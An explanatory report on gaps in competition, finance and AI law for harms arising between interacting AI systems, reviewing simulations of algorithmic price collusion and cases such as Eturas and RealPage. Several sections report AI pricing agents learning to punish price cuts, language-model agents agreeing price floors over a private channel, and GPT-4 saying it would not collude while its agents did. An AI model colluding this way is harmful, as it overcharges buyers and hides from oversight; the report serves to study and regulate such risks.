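# Gaps in existing regulation for harms that arise between AI systems, such as algorithmic collusion and emergent escalation

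## Which harms can interacting AI systems cause, and what makes a rule apply to an event?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm by reacting to one another, even when none of them is broken or misused. In algorithmic collusion, pricing or trading algorithms reach and sustain outcomes that are worse for the other side of the market than competition would produce, with or without an agreement between people. In emergent escalation, a conflict or price spiral intensifies because systems keep reacting to one another, although nobody chose that result. Laws on competition, finance, cybersecurity, infrastructure and AI might all cover such events, but each applies only under certain conditions, and even a large harm may not meet them.

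Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, which they each buy for £20. If they competed hard, the price would end up at about £22. Both owners let software set the price, and their only instruction to it is to maximise profit. When one program cuts its price, the other matches the cut within minutes, so cutting wins no customers for long and costs both shops money. When one program raises its price, the other often follows. After some weeks, both shops charge £30 and the price stays there. The owners have never met, neither told the software to cooperate, and the programs exchanged no messages. The £30 price is supracompetitive, meaning it is higher than competing firms would reach.

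The figures are invented, but the mechanism is a familiar concern. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, analyses a very similar case with AI sales agents in an online marketplace. There is also evidence from laboratories and from German petrol stations that pricing software can arrive at collusive prices by itself.

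It is far from obvious which authority, if any, could act. A competition authority would normally start by looking for an agreement between the shops, and there isn't one. A consumer protection agency would check whether anyone misled the buyers, but they paid the £30 shown on the web page. An AI regulator would check whether its statute covers kettle pricing. If 50,000 people buy the kettle, each loses only £8, but together they overpay by £400,000.

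### Agents that react to one another

The programs in the kettle case are simple. Much of the newer worry is about agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. For agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, Reid and colleagues' test is whether the system runs in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. Software that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent by that test. An agent need not use a language model, though, since self-driving cars and chess engines also run in loops of this kind.

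A multi-agent system contains two or more agents, at least one of which can change what another does or what information it has. This influence can pass through a message, a call to another program, a file that both can edit or a public price list. People can create such a system without intending to, as the two kettle sellers did.

Who runs the linked agents matters a great deal for regulation. A company that runs all of them can log them, change their instructions and switch them off. When the agents belong to different firms in a marketplace, control depends on contracts and the platform's terms. When strangers' agents interact on the open internet, there may be no governance of the interaction at all.

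In *New Report*, a February 2025 announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that most of the dynamics it warned about had not yet emerged. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations still rarely connected agents on purpose. Companies run many agents, but mostly in-house or on tightly scripted customer work. Much of the evidence about language-model agents therefore comes from simulations. Pricing and trading software, by contrast, has been interacting in real markets for years.

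### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) offers the most widely useful classification of these harms. It distinguishes three types of failure by whether the agents share the same objective and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared objective. To test this, the team fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. On the same simulated road, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model followed a valid convention, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

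They use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among agents with different but overlapping objectives that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. Their low-stakes example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everybody had one, restaurants would be fully booked and still half empty in the evening. Arms races and depleted fisheries also count, and language models have produced both in simulations.

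Collusion is cooperation we don't want, as in the kettle market, where customers depend on the sellers competing. Hammond and colleagues warn that it may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm, and that some forms of AI collusion may currently be lawful.

They also expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from the agents' objectives, and a more capable agent can pursue a bad objective more effectively. If that is right, regulators can't wait for better technology to deal with the harms that competition and security law are concerned with.

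Miscoordination and conflict are both cooperation failures, in which agents produce an outcome that is worse for all of them, or for everyone else, than one they could have reached by coordinating. Collusion is the opposite problem. Emergent escalation is harder to classify. A simulated arms race is plainly conflict. But in 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million, which is hard to call collusion because nobody stood to gain. Hammond and colleagues mention the textbook in a footnote on collusion and again as an example of a feedback loop. They place feedback loops under "destabilising dynamics", one of seven risk factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. The second classification seems better, because escalation describes how a situation develops over time and can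 happen whatever the agents' objectives are.

### How a rule comes to apply

Lawyers usually ask whether an event meets a rule's trigger, the set of conditions under which the rule applies, rather than whether the event was harmful in general. The trigger often includes a threshold for how severe the event must be, measured for example in deaths, money, number of users or hours of outage.

An invented but fairly ordinary reporting duty might read: "A licensed operator must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning that a fault in its system has caused an outage of more than four hours or losses above £1 million." Five parts of this rule determine whether it applies. "Licensed operator" defines who is covered, and "fault" is the conduct that must have occurred. The threshold is four hours or £1 million. "In its system has caused" ties the harm to one operator, and "learning" makes the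 duty depend on that operator noticing. An event that doesn't meet all five conditions need not be reported under this rule, however bad it was.

The kettle case fails on all five parts, but each part can also fail separately, and each failure creates a different kind of gap.

- Scope gap: the rule does not cover the firm, sector or system. A duty on licensed banks does not reach a trading agent that an unlicensed start-up runs.
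- Conduct gap: the rule requires an element, such as agreement or intent, that the event lacks. The kettle sellers never agreed to anything.
- Threshold gap: the harm is real but below the severity that the rule requires, often because it is spread over many people or many small events. A four-hour limit lets through a hundred outages of three hours each.
- Attribution gap: the rule requires one responsible system or firm, and the harm has no single cause. Ten firms' agents each draw a reasonable amount from a shared service, and together they bring it down.
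- Detection gap: the rule applies, but nobody is placed to see that the event has happened. Each shop knows its own costs and sales, each customer knows one price, and no one holds the whole picture.

Drafters struggle to define the scope of rules for AI agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of how laws and official guidance on four continents define agentic AI, concludes that the instruments are both too broad and too narrow, because they cover systems with no special agentic risk and miss the engineering decisions that make an agent dangerous. Part of the difficulty is choosing what should trigger a rule. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, ties its heavier duties to a system's intended use or, for general-purpose models, largely to the computing power used to train them. California and New York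 use the developer's size instead, which avoids some classification problems but may leave out a highly capable agent from a small company.

A rule that requires a certain kind of conduct may fail to apply because the conduct didn't occur, or because the evidence can't show whether it did. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that even full access to a model's internal workings may not settle whether coordination was intentional or simply emerged. Researchers routinely write that agents "collude" or "negotiate", but a court that has to find intent can't infer it from those words. Reid and colleagues, for example, explain that they use such words to describe a pattern of behaviour, without implying intent.

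Harm becomes harder to attribute as more parties are involved. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if an agent learns a strategy from thousands of others on a platform for agents and then does damage with it, the harm may be untraceable to any single person's choices. Reid and colleagues add that each firm logs only its own agents, so events can't be traced across companies unless someone has built a way to join the logs. Hammond and colleagues note that joint and several liability, an existing doctrine under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible, could help once it is clear who answers for each agent. Establishing that is difficult, because often neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should reasonably have expected it.

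Most failures of an AI agent hurt the firm that runs it, so the firm has a reason to look for them, but collusion usually makes the firm money. The firm therefore has the least reason to report what its pricing software does, even though it has the best view of it. Public databases of AI incidents do little to help detect collusion, since they mostly record harms that have already become public.

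More than one of these gaps can apply to the same harm. If a legislature extended the invented duty to retailers but still required a fault, the change would not help kettle buyers. A gap analysis, which systematically compares possible harms with the rules that might apply, therefore has to check each part of a rule's trigger.

### Gaps, weak enforcement and lawful conduct

Harm can also go unanswered when a rule plainly applies but the authority lacks the people or money to enforce it. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, reportedly had 125 staff across its six units in late 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice wanted 200 for implementing the Act alone. Gardhouse and colleagues put the office's base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute.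 A new statute would not fix these shortages and might well worsen them by giving the same people more to enforce. Weak enforcement can be hard to distinguish from a detection gap, but if someone with the necessary powers could have seen the event had they looked, the problem is probably enforcement.

In other cases, lawmakers have left the conduct lawful. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) distinguishes machine behaviour that is deviant, meaning that it departs from technical or social expectations, from behaviour that is unlawful and from the narrower class that is criminal. His example of mere deviance is two agents that distort prices in an online marketplace without breaking any explicit rule. People have long done something similar through tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to one another without agreeing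 to do so. There has generally been reluctance to punish this under competition law, partly because a ban would be hard to obey when sellers can hardly ignore their rivals' prices.

Those who think existing law is enough tend to say that many alleged gaps are either an underfunded regulator or a choice that somebody dislikes. That is a fair challenge, and anyone who claims a gap should have to meet it. But a choice that lawmakers made with shopkeepers in mind may not suit software that reprices every few minutes. Whether it does is a policy question, which can't be settled by calling the situation a gap or a deliberate choice.

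Most claims of a gap rest on a more general diagnosis, that sector rules mostly assume one firm, one failure and one moment, as when a bank reports that its payment system broke down on a particular day. The kettle market doesn't fit this pattern, because it involves two firms, no failure and no particular date. Gardhouse and colleagues make a version of this argument about the AI Act, which in their view wrongly assumes that risks can be traced to a single technical artefact, assessed at a fixed time and attributed to a set of actors defined in advance. The diagnosis is plausible, but an argument about one statute can't establish it for competition, finance, cybersecurity and infrastructure as well. The automatic circuit breakers used by stock exchanges are at least one obvious counterexample, since they halt trading when prices move too sharply, without anyone first having to identify who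 was responsible.

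## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

The kettle example assumed that each program would match the other's price cuts, but real pricing software might not. If both programs were designed only to increase sales, the shops would undercut each other until the kettle cost about £22. The worry about algorithmic collusion therefore depends on whether software designed only to maximise profit tends to reach high prices and keep them there.

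Pricing algorithms often learn to collude in simulations. Evidence from real markets is much more limited, and some of the high prices in simulations may come from algorithms learning poorly rather than from what economists would normally call collusion.

### Why undercutting can stop paying

Suppose both shops charge £30. If one drops to £28, it wins customers from its rival and earns more profit while the rival stays at £30. But if the rival responds by cutting to £25 for a week, the first shop can easily lose more that week than it gained. If the rival then goes back to £30, the first shop does best to do the same and keep its price there. Economists call this a reward-punishment scheme.

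Nobody has to write the scheme into the software, because a program can discover it by trial and error. Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a simple method in which the program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, such as "last period I charged 1.78 and my rival charged 1.62", and each column is a price that the program could charge next. The number in a cell estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation, with future profit counting for less than present profit. After every period, the program corrects the cell that it has just used:

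new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, which is below 1, is the weight on the future.

The last term lets a program learn about punishment. Undercutting earns a high profit at first, but if the rival responds, both prices end up low. Even the best estimate in that situation is poor, which lowers the program's estimate for undercutting. The program also tries random prices now and then, so it can find that raising its price after a price war leads back to better situations. Both programs are learning at the same time, so each one's experiments also change what the other learns.

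### Two sellers in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the experiment that much of the later work copies. Two firms sell similar products, which each cost 1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. If each firm picks its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47, which serves as the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The programs could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. They stored only the previous period's two prices, so the table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. They had no information about the demand formula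 and could communicate only through prices.

To measure how collusive the outcome was, the team used the profit gain:

Δ = (profit observed − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 when the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. In almost a fifth of the cases where both programs settled on the same price, that price was 1.78. The demand formula then gives each firm sales of 0.414, so each earns 0.78 × 0.414 = 0.323. The competitive profit is 0.223 and the monopoly profit is 0.338, so Δ = (0.323 − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223), or about 0.87. The price has risen only about two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level, but the firms collect most of the extra profit because profit barely changes as the price nears that level.

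Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. It was 0.85 in the settings they examined most closely. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, which is still a lot of collusion for markets of that size. When they made one firm's costs a quarter of the other's, Δ was still 0.71.

High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, so the team tested this directly. After the programs had settled, the team forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies again. In the next period, the other program cut its price by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. The program that had been forced to cut didn't return to its original price right away either, and on average priced just above its rival. In most cases, prices returned to their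 original level within five to seven periods.

Under the demand formula, cutting the price from 1.78 to about 1.60 raises the firm's profit from 0.323 to about 0.355 for one period. In the next period, with both prices near 1.54, it earns about 0.25. The loss in that one period of punishment is more than twice the gain from the cut, and recovery takes several more periods. Over the whole episode, the forced cut reduced the firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average, and such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

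Two further checks suggest that the high prices were not an accident. When the programs had no memory, and so couldn't detect whether a rival had undercut them, they made only modest gains. When the team lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, Δ dropped to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from limiting the programs to 15 fixed prices. The programs therefore priced roughly competitively when punishment was impossible or couldn't deter them.

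### Slow learning, poor learning and high prices without threats

The obvious practical objection is that the programs learn too slowly. In a typical configuration they needed about 850,000 periods before their behaviour stopped changing. That would take about 19 months for a shop that repriced every minute and over 2,000 years for one that repriced daily, and the shop would be charging random prices for much of that time. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices began to rise much earlier, but they accept that the time scale is an open issue. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) treats real-time Q-learning as impractical in real markets. Its own algorithm arrived at a very simple strategy, which is to cooperate with a rival that cooperates and punish a deviation for one period.

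Newer algorithms can learn to collude faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern type of learning algorithm in the same kind of two-firm market, without restricting it to a short list of prices. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks if they set one price a minute.

A deeper objection is that the programs may have learned badly. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, credits Abada and Lambin (2023), among others, with showing that apparently collusive prices can result from too little exploration. Researchers now distinguish genuine collusion, in which a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the programs just haven't found a profitable price cut (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025). Calvano and colleagues recount that in an early study by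 Waltman and Kaymak (2008), programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such programs have no means of punishing a rival, so the high prices probably resulted from a failure to learn.

Whether pricing algorithms learn to collude depends heavily on their design. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites simulations in which Q-learning programs that explore enough don't collude, and finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing. Asker and colleagues found that prices can depend on whether a program also learns from what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replied to an earlier version of that work. They trace the disagreement to how the programs explore, and maintain that programs that explore at random do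 learn genuinely collusive strategies.

The forced price cut is good evidence for their view, at least for the programs they tested, but it doesn't show that most high algorithmic prices are genuine collusion in their sense. Frick found punishments strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. In the others, a program could have gained by cutting its price, but typically only by something like hundredths of a percent. Spurious collusion that costs a firm so little might last a long time, because the firm would hardly notice its software's mistake.

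High prices also don't require a threat or a mistake. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove this for a market in which one seller moves first. That seller uses a learning program guaranteed to earn about as much, over time, as the best single price it could have charged throughout. The second seller then chooses the pricing that earns it the most against that program, which can be a fixed random pattern that never reacts to anything. Prices still end up close to the monopoly level. Roughly, the second seller gains by keeping many of its own prices high, because the learner then earns more by charging high prices too.

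Buyers pay the same whether the prices come from genuine collusion or bad learning. But a rule aimed at retaliation would miss sellers who never retaliate, and better software might fix the bad learning while making collusion more reliable.

### Language models need no training period

Large language models remove the objection about time because they come already trained, and a shopkeeper can instruct one in ordinary English. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' market for runs of 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and could write itself short notes on its plans and what it had learned. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit, and nothing in the prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation. The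 agents could not message each other.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged it to experiment and reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first produced clearly higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level, and in some runs the price went above what a monopolist would charge. Both instructions look harmless, and few merchants would guess that the choice between them could affect their customers.

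The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such notes may not reflect what drives a model's choices, so the researchers tested their effect. They went back to early periods of completed runs, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, which the researchers put at about 5% of the monopolist's mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. So the fear of a price war, or at least text that expresses it, raises prices, but a 5% effect leaves most of the mark-up unexplained.

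The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiments. Fish and colleagues estimated that, under the more collusive instructions, an agent cut its price by only about 0.01 in the period after its rival cut by 0.10. This is consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, as they argue, but the response is much smaller than the 13% cut in Calvano and colleagues' test.

Fish and colleagues report that their results with GPT-4 also hold for the newer GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, and for markets in which the two firms use different kinds of pricing agent. They also asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered that it would not, so a careful merchant who asked the same question could be wrongly reassured.

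When agents can talk to one another, they may make an agreement. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published results from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run competing vending-machine businesses. Fish and colleagues note that the models could communicate by means other than their prices, and used those means to collude.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also observed collusion in a pricing game with three to eight agents, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The agents paid identical wholesale prices, and each was told to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost at once. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Without the channel, the agents still matched one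 another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

The agreed price floors are strong evidence of collusion, but the price matching is harder to interpret. Sellers with identical costs should also end up charging identical prices when they compete fiercely, so collusion would show in the price level, which Anthropic doesn't report. Its broader explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to act alike, which can make competition disappear. This leaves open what happens when the models differ.

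### Sellers that use different software

In most of these experiments, every seller uses the same software. Real competitors often buy theirs from different suppliers, and different programs might have trouble coordinating. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the earlier simulations, describes a test in which a faster-learning algorithm exploited a slower one rather than colluding with it.

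Lee ran a much fuller test, placing four sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for 200 periods and varying which language model ran each one. Lee used the cheapest model from each of Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The sellers couldn't communicate. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods for eight of Lee's eleven combinations, each run 20 times. A run counts as settled if its prices had almost stopped changing.

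| Sellers in the market | Profit gain, Δ | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
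| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Markets that settled usually did so within 30 periods, whereas Q-learning took hundreds of thousands. Different models given the same instructions in the same market produced anything from near-competition to near-monopoly.

The four GPT sellers charged the highest average price in the table, even though their profit gain (Δ) was below zero, which would normally suggest fierce competition. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, which hurt the sellers as well. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where every seller opened at 3.00 and stayed there. Each earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Because of those four runs, customers in the all-Gemini market were on average worse off than under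 a monopoly. An authority that looked only for unusually high profits would miss such markets.

Mixing models didn't reliably protect buyers. Averaged over all runs, Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairing Gemini with Claude produced more collusion than using either model alone. Lee's explanation is that Gemini starts with the highest price and stops lowering it while it is still high, and its partners then accept that level. The market with one of each model was much more competitive. The evidence for that result is stronger than for the effects in individual two-model markets, none of which remains statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

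Lee's sellers also kept prices high without much retaliation. After the first 30 periods, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, it lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller did so only 18% of the time. DeepSeek sellers benefited from this. In the market they shared with Gemini, they charged 1.79 against Gemini's 1.85 and earned considerably more. A seller whose software keeps prices high can therefore earn less than a rival that charges slightly less, which would make it harder to identify the seller responsible by looking at who profited.

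These results come from one prompt, one simulated market and four small models. Lee doesn't expect the ranking of the models to last. Lee's GPT sellers also differed from those in the study by Fish and colleagues, which suggests that a model's developer is a poor predictor of how it will price. Still, the results weaken the hope that differences between suppliers will prevent collusion on their own.

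### Evidence from real markets

Pricing software is common outside the laboratory. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic, among other airlines, have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. They also cite work by Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That faster growth could reflect collusion or better knowledge of what customers will pay.

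*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) examines German petrol stations that adopted pricing software, including some in markets with just two stations. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it from how their prices behaved. According to Lee's summary, margins in two-station markets rose after both stations adopted the software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped a station forecast demand or manage stock, a lone adopter should also have gained. The result is consistent with the extra margin coming from the two programs reacting to each other.

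Lee calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "substantial", which seems fair, but there is much less evidence that it does so through learned collusion. Musolff (2022) found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) showed a different mechanism, in which prices can rise for all sellers simply because some have faster pricing technology than others. The petrol study remains the closest thing to a field test, and it covers one product in one country.

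Even with better price data, an investigator would probably need access to the software to tell whether pricing programs have learned to collude. High margins at two petrol stations could come from programs that punish price cuts, from programs that learned badly, or from a rule that a manager typed in. Calvano and colleagues controlled both programs, so they could force a price cut and watch the response. An outsider can't do that to a petrol station, and firms rarely disclose how their software works.

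## Does competition law reach algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement?

Competition law usually does not reach these algorithms. Its central rule, in both the United States and the European Union, forbids rivals to coordinate, but a high price is not illegal in itself. The rule plainly applies when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the deal. American courts disagree about whether it applies when rivals hand their pricing to a shared tool. Most lawyers think nobody has broken the law when separate programs learn to keep prices high just by observing each other, as in the kettle market.

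### What the law means by an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Hovenkamp, co-author of a standard treatise on American antitrust law, explains in a 2026 essay that each of the three words requires an agreement between at least two independent actors. The agreement needn't be written, and a court can infer it from circumstances. But charging the same prices isn't by itself an agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, which lawyers also call conscious parallelism, as "not in itself unlawful".

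How courts classify an agreement affects how strictly they judge it. They treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal per se, meaning they condemn it without studying its effects on the market. Executives can go to prison for it, and victims can sue for three times their losses. Courts judge most other agreements, such as an ordinary contract between a software supplier and a customer, under the milder "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

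Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices". In a 1972 case about dye makers, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice, roughly, as firms knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they stop short of an agreement. The court has since held that this requires direct or indirect contact between the firms, and that each firm remains free to adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. In 1993, in a case about wood pulp, it added that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible. Article 101 may therefore not reach the kettle sellers, whose only contact was through the prices they posted for customers.

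### Why courts leave tacit collusion alone

Courts tolerate tacit collusion even though it harms buyers as much as a cartel that charges the same price. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi's 2026 article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, attributes this tolerance to two practical problems.

One difficulty is proof. Suppose the wholesale price of a kettle rises from £20 to £27 and both shops raise their price to £30 on the same morning. An outsider sees the same pattern as in the collusive market, though each shop would have raised its price whatever the other did. In the *Text Messaging* case, mobile carriers had raised their prices for text messages. An American appeals court observed that competitors in concentrated markets watch each other closely, and in 2015 it ruled for the carriers because the evidence didn't show that they had agreed to the increases.

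The other problem is finding a workable remedy. A judge could order the shops to charge £22, but would then have to revise the figure whenever costs changed, which is a price regulator's job. Ordering the shops to ignore each other's prices would be worse, because a shop needs to see its rival's price to be sure of undercutting it. Hiding prices from rivals would usually hide them from customers too. Sethi concludes that any rule against traditional tacit collusion would deter some behaviour that is good for buyers.

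### When software carries out a human deal

Competition law still applies when sellers agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, an executive who sold posters on Amazon's American marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on prices and then used pricing algorithms to coordinate changes. Topkins agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. A year later Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, another online poster seller, £163,371. Trod and its rival GB eye had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's British site when no third seller was cheaper, and set their repricing software accordingly. GB eye was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

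These were conventional cartels that used software to carry out their agreements. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for prices its algorithm sets, much as it would be for prices set by an employee. But Topkins was convicted because there was an agreement. If two sellers had never spoken and their programs had learned not to undercut each other, customers might have seen the same prices, and Topkins would probably have committed no crime.

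### Rivals that share one platform or pricing tool

Competition law is harder to apply when competitors deal with the same intermediary instead of with one another, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The intermediary is the hub, its separate contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and any understanding among the competitors is the rim.

The leading European case concerns Eturas, a booking system that about 30 Lithuanian travel agencies shared. In 2009 its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that a national court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had joined a concerted practice. An agency could rebut this, for example by showing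 that it had publicly objected, reported the cap or systematically given bigger discounts. But the court also held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it. *Eturas* therefore extends the idea of agreement to companies that stay silent, but only if they know what is going on.

American courts have split on pricing tools. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a Seattle court held in December 2024 that a claim of algorithmic price-fixing by landlords could go ahead under the per se rule. Two courts dismissed similar claims about hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* and *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech given in spring 2026, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said the hotel claims failed mainly because the customers hadn't alleged a "rim", meaning an agreement among the competitors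 that used the same hub. He considers the rim decisive in these cases, whether the hub is a spreadsheet or a large language model.

The federal appeals court for the western states also ruled for the hotels in *Gibson* in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Sethi reads the ruling to mean that competitors that all subscribe to the same recommendation service are engaged only in conscious parallelism. Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong. The hotels didn't have to accept the software's recommendations but usually did, and an "autopilot" feature could load them directly into a hotel's own system.

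Hovenkamp's criticism is harder to reconcile with his own account of price-fixing. He treats software that collects data and sends back analysis as an information exchange, which is often lawful, and says it becomes price-fixing when each subscriber commits to charging the recommended price. The hotels had made no such commitment. The Justice Department does not require one. *Collusion By Code* (2026), the law firm Sheppard Mullin's summary of the department's court filings, quotes its position that price-fixing can occur even if the algorithm only "recommends, rather than mandates, certain prices". The department looks at whether competitors knowingly pool confidential data and rely on the result. This is a better test for software, because a landlord who accepts nearly every recommendation has given up independent pricing whether or not a contract requires it. The *Gibson* claim might still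 have failed under this test, because on appeal it did not rest on the hotels pooling confidential data.

### RealPage

The most important of these cases concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. When one of its executives was asked what part the software had played in a 14.5% rise in Nashville's rents, he replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025.

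According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products gave landlords pricing advice based partly on confidential records from their competitors, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The department alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information, and that they had agreed to use software they knew would align their prices. It separately accused RealPage of using its data to monopolise the market for such software.

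Some of the software's built-in rules allegedly pushed rents up. The software calculated a price range from what competitors charged, and could recommend a rent above that range but not below it. If similar flats nearby let for $1,500 to $1,900, for example, it might recommend $1,950 to a landlord with a full building, but would never recommend $1,450, even to one with empty units. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies and market trends at user meetings that RealPage ran.

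RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes between running the software and training the models behind it:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use confidential data from other owners' properties. There are narrow exceptions, such as for a new building with too little history of its own, which can borrow data from a different metropolitan area.
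- RealPage may train models on other owners' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force. Its three existing models may not pick out geographic effects below the level of a state, and any new model must be national.
- A landlord must be able to let recommendations fall below the bottom of the price range by as much as they can exceed the top. Landlords must set their own limits for accepting recommendations automatically, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting or make it harder to refuse.
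- RealPage may not host discussions of pricing strategies, or of market trends based on confidential data.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that period by up to 18 months. The government can also inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

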